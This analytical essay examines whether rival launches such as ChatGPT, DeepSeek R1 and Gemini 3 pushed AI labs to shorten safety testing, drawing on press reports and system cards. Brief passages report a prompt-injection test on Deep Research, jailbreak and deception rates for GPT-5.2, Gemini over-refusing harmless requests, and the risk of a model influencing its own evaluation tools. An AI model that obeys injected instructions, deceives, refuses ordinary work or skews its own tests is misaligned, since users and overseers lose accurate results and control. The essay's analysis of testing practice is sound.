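Google's review process was not strict even before ChatGPT. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and in Google Cloud's work for customers. Gebru said that people who warned of harm at Google had never had much power, and that her team had been lucky to be invited to a meeting. Others at the company told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

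### The pressure continues with Gemini

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, the family of models it later renamed Bard after. Pichai wrote that the company was approaching the work "boldly and responsibly" (Fortune, 2023). Google made a promotional video using still images and written prompts, and edited out the waiting time, so that Gemini appeared to be talking with a person about live video. The video misled people about how the product worked, which is a fault in marketing, not in safety testing.

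Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family, is more relevant. Google announced it in December 2023, before finishing its usual safety tests, and said it would come out early the next year. Google released it about nine weeks later, in February 2024, in a product called Gemini Advanced. Competition hadn't let up. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still boasting that week of having the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which was almost a year old. Google seems to have hurried the announcement, but it then waited two months to release the model, which suggests it wouldn't skip testing to catch up. However, it may have had other reasons for waiting, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time it spent on tests.

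Later that month Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from making images of people. The pictures came from an older model that Google had attached to the Gemini app. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Because the tuning was meant to reduce bias, the episode was a failure to test a safeguard as well as a failure of product quality. Some employees blamed a general rush to ship. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

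A former high-level employee later anonymously described "shortcuts" at Google in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The headline concerns the launch of Gemini, but the employee describes the 2023 review of Bard, including Gennai's changes to it, so the account mostly repeats the earlier story and adds little about Gemini. The one new detail is that some employees had wanted to examine Bard's training data because early results worried them, and managers allegedly refused, saying Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

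By early 2024 it had also become harder to link Google's mistakes to ChatGPT's launch in particular. Google added unreliable AI answers to its search page that spring, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as an attempt to catch up with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was about 18 months old by then, and Google had several competitors with newer models. Google was also changing its approach to testing. In April 2024 it moved some of its responsible AI teams closer to the people building models and said in *Building for our AI future* that it was investing more in testing and evaluations.

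### ChatGPT or Bing?

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, was preparing to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. That threatened Google more directly than a free chatbot from a startup did. Mollman (2023) writes that the speed of Microsoft's launch caught Google off guard. Google might have hurried because of Bing even if ChatGPT had failed.

The dates suggest that Google reacted to ChatGPT before it reacted to Bing. Pichai changed the company's plans and Walker addressed the review council in December 2022, whereas news of Microsoft's plans for Bing came out in January, according to The Star's *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI ‘Bard’ to early testers* (2023). Google may have heard about Microsoft's plans privately before then. Bing is still a good explanation for why Google announced Bard when it did, the day before Microsoft's launch event.

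Meta is a partial comparison because it had no search engine competing with Bing. After ChatGPT's release, Meta employees also sent memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to one person who spoke to the Washington Post. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that the company's own chatbot, released three months before ChatGPT, had been boring because Meta had made it safe. This suggests that ChatGPT could create pressure for faster approval even without Bing. But it is weak evidence that reviews got shorter, because it doesn't show that managers agreed to speed them up.

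Microsoft's behaviour, however, suggests that a company can push caution aside for a promising product without a rival surprising it. As OpenAI's partner, Microsoft had seen the technology early, and from the summer of 2022 Nadella was pressing every product team to adopt AI. In October, before ChatGPT was released, Microsoft broke up most of one of its largest technology ethics teams. After the new Bing came out in February 2023, users reported disturbing conversations and Microsoft limited the length of chats. Even so, the Times' 15 sources at Microsoft and Google said that ChatGPT's success made both companies more willing to take risks. In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later.

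The threat to Google's search revenue is better understood as the way ChatGPT's launch had its effect than as another competing explanation, which is how it is sometimes presented. Google's search business was worth $149 billion. If users were leaving it for chatbots, Google's weekly cost of delay, c, went up. Gebru likewise thought Google might now see its core business as under threat and so decide to take a risk.

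Pichai has given a different reason. The AI Corner's *Sundar Pichai's 10-move restructuring playbook* quotes him recalling that after ChatGPT he felt "the Overton window had changed", meaning that the public had become ready to accept things it would previously have rejected. If people would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, Google had less to lose by releasing one, and H went down. Google similarly told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Both effects probably contributed, but an agreement between rivals to slow down would have addressed only Gebru's concern.

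ChatGPT probably caused Google to speed up its approvals in December, and Bing probably influenced when Google announced Bard.

### Shorter tests or overruled findings?

Nobody has published how long Google's reviews took before or after ChatGPT. The years Google held back Meena and LaMDA don't measure testing time, because a finished chatbot can sit unreleased without anyone testing it. It would be fairer to compare Bard with the version of LaMDA that Google put in AI Test Kitchen in August 2022, since both were limited releases of related models. That would require the dates when reviewers received each version and submitted their conclusions. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so the same competition didn't stop every lab from testing at length.

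Even if the Green Lane made reviews faster, the time saved may not have been testing time. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that review requests went into an online form that sent no alerts, that reviewers had no deadline unless a team said it was about to launch, and that a request could wait while the person responsible was out of the office. The employee also said many reviewers had no technical background. Google could have saved days or weeks just by making someone answer the requests. Letting teams review their own products is more worrying, because a team that wants to launch has a reason to be lenient.

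There is some evidence that Google's staff had less time to look for harm. Employees told Bloomberg that development was moving too fast for them to study potential harms properly. The alleged refusal to let staff examine Bard's training data would be a clear case of Google dropping work because of a rival, but the allegation comes from only one anonymous person. Google also cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, including at least three in the responsible AI team, and a smaller team may have less time for each product regardless of what rivals do.

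The evidence that Google discounted what its reviewers found is much stronger. Sources told two newspapers about the overruled evaluation, and Gennai confirms that she changed the document and that senior leaders went ahead. Testing reduces harm only if the lab fixes the problems it finds, and Bard might still have launched on 21 March even if its reviewers had had twice as long.

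## Did DeepSeek R1 shorten testing at American labs?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Over the next three months, several American labs released models with late or missing safety documents. R1 may not have caused all of this, since OpenAI had scheduled its next model before R1 came out. A late document also doesn't prove that a lab tested less.

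### What was surprising about R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Rivals already knew that DeepSeek was building one. DeepSeek (2024) had put a preview online on 20 November, reported that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised open models "soon". When OpenAI presented its next reasoning models a month later, Willison's *Live blog* (2024) listed DeepSeek's preview among the competitors.

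Rivals hadn't expected such a good model at such a low price. DeepSeek (2025) reported that R1 performed on par with the full o1, which OpenAI had released only the month before. DeepSeek also published the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell it. VentureBeat compared the prices for developers, who pay by the token, a fragment of a word. A million tokens of input cost $15 with o1 and $0.55 with R1, and a million tokens of output cost $60 with o1 and $2.19 with R1. For both input and output, o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1.

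R1 also seemed cheap to train. DeepSeek had said in December that an earlier model took two months and less than $6 million to build. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the extra cost of turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 at $294,000. But DeepSeek published that figure only in September 2025, so it can't have influenced what rivals did in January.

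Investors reacted a week after R1's release, on 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* describes this as the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips, though analysts at the investment bank Cantor disagreed. The more direct threat to OpenAI was that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. If users were leaving, each week of delay would do OpenAI more harm.

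### What the labs released next

The table lists the main American releases from the end of January to mid-April 2025. The last column shows the number of days from a model's first public release to the publication of its system card, which Google and Meta call a model card. Releases to paying subscribers only count as public.

| Model | Release | Plan before R1 | Did R1 bring it forward? | Safety document |
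|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 31 January | Announced for the end of January | Reports conflict | Same day |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | Not announced, but OpenAI had announced the underlying o3 | Suspected, unconfirmed | 23 days later |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February | Announced, and already late | No known evidence | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February | No public date | No known evidence | Same day |
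| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February | Rumoured in December | No known evidence | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | No public date | No known evidence | 22 days later |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | Promised for "early 2025" | No known evidence | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No public date | No known evidence | None |

OpenAI published system cards with some of its releases in this period but not others, so whatever caused the omissions did not affect every release. The o3-mini system card is dated 31 January, the day of the release (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also released GPT-4.5 with a card, in which it wrote that extensive evaluations had found no significant increase in risk over existing models (OpenAI, 2025). It released Deep Research and GPT-4.1 without cards.

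### The releases Altman promised to bring forward

Altman's promise is the best evidence that R1 changed anyone's release dates. On the evening of 27 January he called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He didn't name the releases or say how OpenAI would save the time, which it could do by dropping a marketing delay or a test.

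OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already planned to. On 20 December, Altman had said that o3-mini would launch "around the end of January", with the full o3 shortly after. OpenAI began inviting outside safety researchers to test o3-mini that day and took applications until 10 January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked the testers and announced in a post, reproduced by Windows Central (2025), that OpenAI had finalised a version and would ship it in about two weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* reported the same plan, and OpenAI released the model 14 days after Altman's post.

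If the outside testers had finished when Altman thanked them, they had access to o3-mini for at most four weeks, over Christmas, and a researcher who applied on the last day had a week or less. This short window ended before R1 came out, so R1 could have affected only the testing done in the two weeks between the final version and the release.

It is unclear whether R1 led OpenAI to release o3-mini early. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a WIRED report that OpenAI had brought the release forward. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had internally postponed the release to February and then returned to the original date. In that case, R1 would have brought the release forward by days rather than months.

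The full o3 did not come out early. It was expected "shortly after" o3-mini, but OpenAI released it as a standalone product on 16 April, nearly eleven weeks later. If Altman wanted to answer R1 as fast as possible with his strongest model, something delayed him. OpenAI did, however, release an early version of o3 inside Deep Research.

### Meta's emergency teams

Meta's response focused on cost. The Fortune article *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Meta had set up four "war rooms", or emergency teams, to study DeepSeek. Two would work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, a third would look for the data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth would consider how to restructure Meta's Llama models. None of these tasks involved releasing Llama 4 sooner.

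According to the same report, Mathew Oldham, a director of AI infrastructure at Meta, told colleagues that DeepSeek's new model might outperform the next Llama. Such a surprise can delay a release rather than hasten it. An anonymous post described by The Decoder claims that the alarm at Meta began with DeepSeek's December model, V3, which would mean R1 only added to it. Meta replied that it regularly evaluates all competing models and was excited about Llama 4. Meta had already promised Llama 4 for early 2025 and released it on 5 April, so there is no sign that R1 sped up the release.

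### Deep Research without a system card

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February, six days after Altman's promise. It is an agent that searches the web, often for tens of minutes, and writes a long report with sources. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it immediately, but OpenAI didn't publish a system card.

In *We're in Deep Research*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2025) found this hard to reconcile with the commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI had rushed the product out because of R1, to change the conversation, but stressed that nobody had confirmed this.

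OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it had tested the early version of o3, put it through governance reviews and rated it as medium risk, the highest rating its rules then allowed for a release. It said it had also tested the risks of letting the model browse the web, and that it would publish a system card when it opened Deep Research to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. OpenAI believed that a limited release to Pro subscribers required safety testing but not a public account of it. Mowshowitz objected that anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool, so the limit would do little to keep out a determined attacker.

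OpenAI wrote at launch that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks and months. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, asked whether that meant it had so far run only automated tests and no red-teaming.

The system card came out on 25 February, the same day Plus subscribers got access (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had predicted that Plus access would take about a month, so it came roughly a week early. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company did rigorous safety testing before the Pro launch, then more human probing and automated testing before opening the tool to more people. The card also describes red-teaming by outsiders but gives no dates for it, so Brundage's question remains partly unanswered.

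Deep Research needed its own tests because it reads web pages that anyone can write. An attacker can hide instructions in a page for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI tested this on a research version without the full safety training and on the version it released. In one test with images, the attacker tried to make the model put a random location in its answer. The attack worked in 5 of 27 attempts on the research version and 1 of 38 on the released version. The samples are small, but the results suggest that o3-mini's system card, published two days before Deep Research came out, couldn't have replaced Deep Research's missing card.

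Among the releases in the table, the evidence for shortened testing is strongest for Deep Research. Pro subscribers were already using the tool while OpenAI ran some of the tests it wanted to finish before the Plus release. The testing period before the Pro launch was about three weeks shorter than it would have been if OpenAI had waited and released the tool to everyone at once. But OpenAI often releases products in stages and learns from the early users, a practice it calls iterative deployment, and it might have done the same without R1.

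### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, and its announcement didn't mention safety. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said the model was by many accounts the best in the world and called its release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

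Google's defence was that the model was still experimental. It publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past that stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). It seems to have treated an earlier model the same way: Gemini 2.0 Pro came out only as an experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. But a model can do the same harm whatever its developer calls it, and the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day. Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023, before R1 was released, so the label is hard to attribute to R1.

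Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) 22 days after releasing the model on 25 March. In it, Google put off a detailed technical report until the whole Gemini 2.5 series was generally available, and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), an expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting, and that the British government's AI institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Its statement is evidence that outsiders tested the model, but not that they did so before the release.

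OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April. According to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* (2025), the company confirmed that it had no plans to publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, replied in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI has a point if it had already tested and released models that were more dangerous in every relevant way, but outsiders can't check that without test results for GPT-4.1.

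Neither company blamed a competitor, and they may have delayed the documents for more ordinary reasons. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and interviewed developers about them. Reporting was sparse, and in areas such as bias and environmental impact it was getting worse. The developers interviewed said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a rule required them. The study didn't cover tests for weapons or hacking risks, but a lab with the same priorities could easily delay a system card without pressure from a rival.

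### Which labs hurried, and which tested less?

The evidence is strongest against OpenAI. Altman announced that releases would come earlier, OpenAI published one system card late and another not at all, and it finished some of its checks on Deep Research after releasing the tool to paying users. But there is no record of OpenAI dropping or shortening a test it had planned before R1.

There is no public evidence that R1 shortened testing at Google, xAI, Meta or Anthropic. Google published a document late, but there is no evidence that it changed a date because of R1. xAI published no system card for Grok 3, so it is impossible to tell how long it tested the model. Meta's emergency teams show that the company was alarmed, but not that it rushed. Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern of late or missing documents, because it published its system card on the day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though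 that doesn't prove that its tests were thorough.

### Prices, visible reasoning and politics

R1 had other effects on the labs, some of them easier to see. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) reported that o3-mini gave free ChatGPT users access to reasoning for the first time. R1 was free on DeepSeek's website, so OpenAI may have been responding to it. o3-mini's low price is weaker evidence of a response, because OpenAI had already presented it as a cheap model in December.

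DeepSeek also let users read R1's reasoning, while OpenAI had hidden most of o1's. When a Reddit user asked whether that would change, Altman promised a more detailed view and wrote "credit to r1 for updating us", according to a blog post by the technology company VIVE. This change gave OpenAI more to test. Deep Research uses a second model to summarise its reasoning for the user, and OpenAI ran its standard safety tests on that model too.

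In Washington, R1 was used to argue for faster AI development. President Trump called it a "wakeup call" for American industry, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025), and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said that the company's mission was to make sure the US won the race. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to have rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have caused the decision. But R1 gave Sacks a reason to defend the decision, and may have made new testing requirements harder to pass. That could reduce testing for years without changing the date of any one release.

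### R1 or a race already under way?

The strongest evidence that R1 shortened testing comes from the two weeks after its release. Altman said that OpenAI would speed up, and within a week the company released Deep Research, which used a model that OpenAI wasn't yet ready to release on its own. He also told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years (Fortune, 2025). A smaller lead would give OpenAI a stronger reason not to delay releases.

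But American labs were hurrying before R1. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of WIRED's reporting, sources said that OpenAI gave up some "experimental rigor" for speed when it launched o1 in September 2024. In December, critics faulted OpenAI for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it released. Reuters linked OpenAI's work on o3 to growing competition with Google, which already had a Deep Research tool when OpenAI launched its own. OpenAI could have built and rushed its tool to compete with Google. In February 2025, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released three major models within eleven days, which would have put pressure on each of them even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

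The timing of the missing documents also counts against R1 as the cause. OpenAI published a system card for o3-mini on the day of its release, eleven days after R1, but released GPT-4.1 without one twelve weeks after R1. If alarm over R1 had caused the gaps, the worst ones should have come first and then closed as the alarm faded. R1 might have led managers to plan shorter testing for later models, but that slower effect would be hard to separate from the effects of every other launch in those months.

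Much of the shock of R1 was its low price, which a rival could not match just by releasing an expensive model two weeks sooner. Meta put half of its emergency teams on costs, which suggests that its managers saw the problem this way. OpenAI had more to gain from speed, because a visibly better product could win back attention even at a higher price.

R1 probably led OpenAI to release Deep Research some days or weeks sooner, but there is little reason to blame it for the missing documents at Google or for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's launch plan for Deep Research as of 19 January, with the list of tests it meant to finish before any subscriber got access, would show whether the company shortened testing to do so.

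## Do expected launches shorten testing as much as surprises?

ChatGPT and R1 surprised rivals and probably led them to hurry some releases. But if labs also cut testing ahead of launches they see coming, surprise isn't the essential cause. GPT-4o is a good test case, because OpenAI launched it a day before an event Google had already scheduled.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in a live broadcast on 13 May 2024. Google's developer conference, Google I/O, came the next day (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*).

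*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites anonymous sources who said OpenAI chose to launch GPT-4o on 13 May to draw attention away from Google's conference. They said OpenAI knew that Google would introduce AI features there and tease a model with similar abilities to GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI expected the event and roughly what Google would show. OpenAI denies this account and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

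In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests to meet the deadline. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and GPT-4o was the first big test of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The party invitation is weaker evidence of rushed testing than the single week, because a company can plan a party early and still cancel it.

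People at OpenAI confirmed part of this. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that one week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". This person said the team decided afterwards not to do it that way again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

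Because OpenAI knew its launch date in advance, the team could prepare. In April it agreed with the company's leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to review the results. A lab reacting to a surprise launch would not have had those weeks to prepare.

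Kahn and colleagues give a harsher account. One source said that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They pleaded with Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for safety teams, but she said this date could not change. The nine days may cover more kinds of safety work than the Post's single week. Kahn and colleagues also report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its testing by the launch, which conflicts with the Post's account. The safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe.

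The same source said that a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might be more persuasive than OpenAI's rules allowed. OpenAI had rated the model's persuasion risk as medium and had promised not to release any model with a high rating. The researcher told colleagues that the rating might really be high. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. A longer testing window would have caught a real danger only if those later tests were sound, and outsiders can't judge that from what either side told Fortune.

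OpenAI, however, delayed GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, after showing it on stage in May and promising it to subscribers within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Showing it early attracted attention while testing continued, though OpenAI released the text and image features on the day of the demonstration.

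A fixed date changes the trade-off between delay and harm. With the invented figures from the earlier model (k at 0.5 a week, H at $400 million and c at $10 million a week), the best plan without a bonus is still 6.0 weeks of testing, at a total cost of about $80 million. Suppose the lab earns a bonus for upstaging a rival, but only if it launches by a certain day. If the final model is ready four weeks before that day, launching on time costs about $94 million, so a bonus of more than $14 million would make the lab cut two weeks of tests. If the model is ready only one week before, launching on time costs about $253 million, so the bonus would have to exceed $173 million.

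A lab that expects little harm needs much less reason to shorten testing. If H is only $40 million, the best plan is 1.4 weeks of testing, and launching after one week costs less than half a million dollars extra. The Post reported that OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass. That expectation may explain why the leadership kept the date, but it is also a reason for caution, because the tests were meant to check it.

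Nobody has published how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o without Google's conference. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, which began before this launch. A lab may also face deadlines from its investors. Kahn and colleagues' source said that in September 2024 Altman pushed to release o1 almost as soon as it was trained, largely to impress investors in a funding round. Two members of OpenAI's board replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

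### The rumour behind ChatGPT

OpenAI appears to have hurried ChatGPT in 2022 because it feared a rival chatbot that had not yet been announced. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times column from early 2023 carried by Khaleej Times, gave the first detailed account. OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, an executive told employees to release a chatbot in two weeks. People with knowledge of the company said some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The executives also thought that releasing a chatbot built on an older model would bring in useful feedback. ChatGPT came out 13 days later. OpenAI declined to comment.

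Reuters identified the rival as Anthropic in June 2026, in an article republished by Inside Retail. Four people said OpenAI had heard in mid-November that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told staff to produce a competing product as fast as possible. They also said OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant in March 2023, with GPT-4.

The two reports agree on the two-week deadline and the fear of being beaten, but they may share sources, since all of their sources are unnamed. The Times spoke to its sources within about two months of the launch. Reuters published more than three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were openly feuding and racing each other to go public, and people looking back then may overstate the rivalry's role.

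Other accounts of the decision don't mention Anthropic. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes article saying that Altman and colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised tools, then returned to it when those tools failed to catch on inside the company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* reports that Lightcap told CNBC that executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT. Some doubted that it was worth their time. These accounts are compatible with the rumour. OpenAI may have returned to the chatbot because the other tools failed, and allowed only two weeks because it feared a rival.

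The rumour was right that Anthropic had a chatbot but misleading about how soon it would launch. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had held it back to do safety research. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT. OpenAI may therefore have hurried to beat a launch that wasn't imminent, which can happen only when the rival hasn't launched yet.

It isn't clear that OpenAI tested ChatGPT less as a result. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it. OpenAI may have bypassed them, or it may only have considered the release minor. ChatGPT was an updated version of an existing chatbot, so staff may have tested much of it before November. Releasing something older could also put OpenAI ahead of its rivals without hurrying GPT-4,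 its best model.

### The code red and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

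Gemini 3's quality may have been more surprising than its existence. Google said it had improved pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Many in the field thought labs had already made most of the gains they could at that stage. Kahn (2025) mentions speculation in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this progress surprised OpenAI.

OpenAI used the memo mostly to move people and computing power to ChatGPT. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had issued such orders before, to make employees drop lesser tasks and concentrate on one goal. The fast-track reviews that Google proposed after ChatGPT's release were instead aimed directly at the people who approve products.

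OpenAI may also have brought forward the release of GPT-5.2. According to 9to5Mac, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release the model on 9 December as its first response to Gemini 3. The site also wrote that the code red would reportedly bring the next upgrade sooner than expected. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company had rushed. She told Kahn and other reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing, and that OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that she also said the company develops several versions at once. If so, the 29 days between releases don't measure the time OpenAI spent on either model.

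Some evidence supports her. OpenAI's executives said that selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, and Kahn took this to mean that the model was complete before the memo. One early user, Matt Shumer, said he had had access since 25 November, six days before the memo and 16 days before the release. But these early users were testing the model's performance, not its dangers, and OpenAI may have changed the model during those weeks.

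Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, noted that some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 so that it could improve the model. The Wall Street Journal wrote that executives overruled them. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, pointed out that this could mean the release was reckless or that a few people on a larger team disagreed with it. The request may also have had nothing to do with safety, since the employees could have wanted to fix a model that was slow or dull. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness in this case but doubted that a lab releasing a model every month could give each one proper attention.

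OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the day GPT-5.2 was released, describes many tests but gives no dates or durations for them. OpenAI tested the final versions for hacking ability and for the ability to do AI research. Two outside organisations also tested the model. Irregular set it hacking challenges, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.2 belonged in its high-risk category, as it had with the two previous models, and applied the same safeguards. A lab that assumes a model is high-risk has fewer questions to settle before release, so a short testing period may do less harm.

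The card also lists faults that OpenAI left in the model. On a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the faster version of GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 87.8% of the time, down from 97.6% for its predecessor. OpenAI blamed some of the difference on errors in the automatic grading and wrote that it would investigate the rest "for future updates". When testers removed the images that questions referred to and required answers in a strict format, the slower reasoning version made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because it had trouble adapting the others to its systems.

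With more time, OpenAI might have fixed these faults and tested again, or it might have released the model anyway because other results had improved. On samples of real conversations from before the release, the reasoning version was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The card shows that OpenAI found certain faults and postponed work on them, not that it tested too briefly to find them.

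OpenAI did delay one product that month despite the code red and pressure from Gemini 3. It had promised adults-only features for December, but Simo moved them to the first quarter of 2026 because the company was still working on telling teenagers from adults.

### The launch clusters of 2026

By 2026, labs expected their competitors to respond quickly. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI released something, people would bet on the other following soon. Releases did cluster, but labs may finish models at about the same time without cutting tests.

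On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Neither launch could have surprised the other lab into shortening its tests, because both labs had already decided to release. But either lab could have hurried its tests beforehand if it knew or guessed the other's plans.

There is some evidence that Anthropic was short of time. It said in its system card that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing Opus 4.6 because of time pressure. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers had been given only days with the model, and that even Anthropic was now releasing models every month or two. The pressure could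 have come from OpenAI's expected launch, but a lab that releases models that often would be short of time even without a rival's launch to beat.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the launch date is the only sign of a rush, and it isn't enough.

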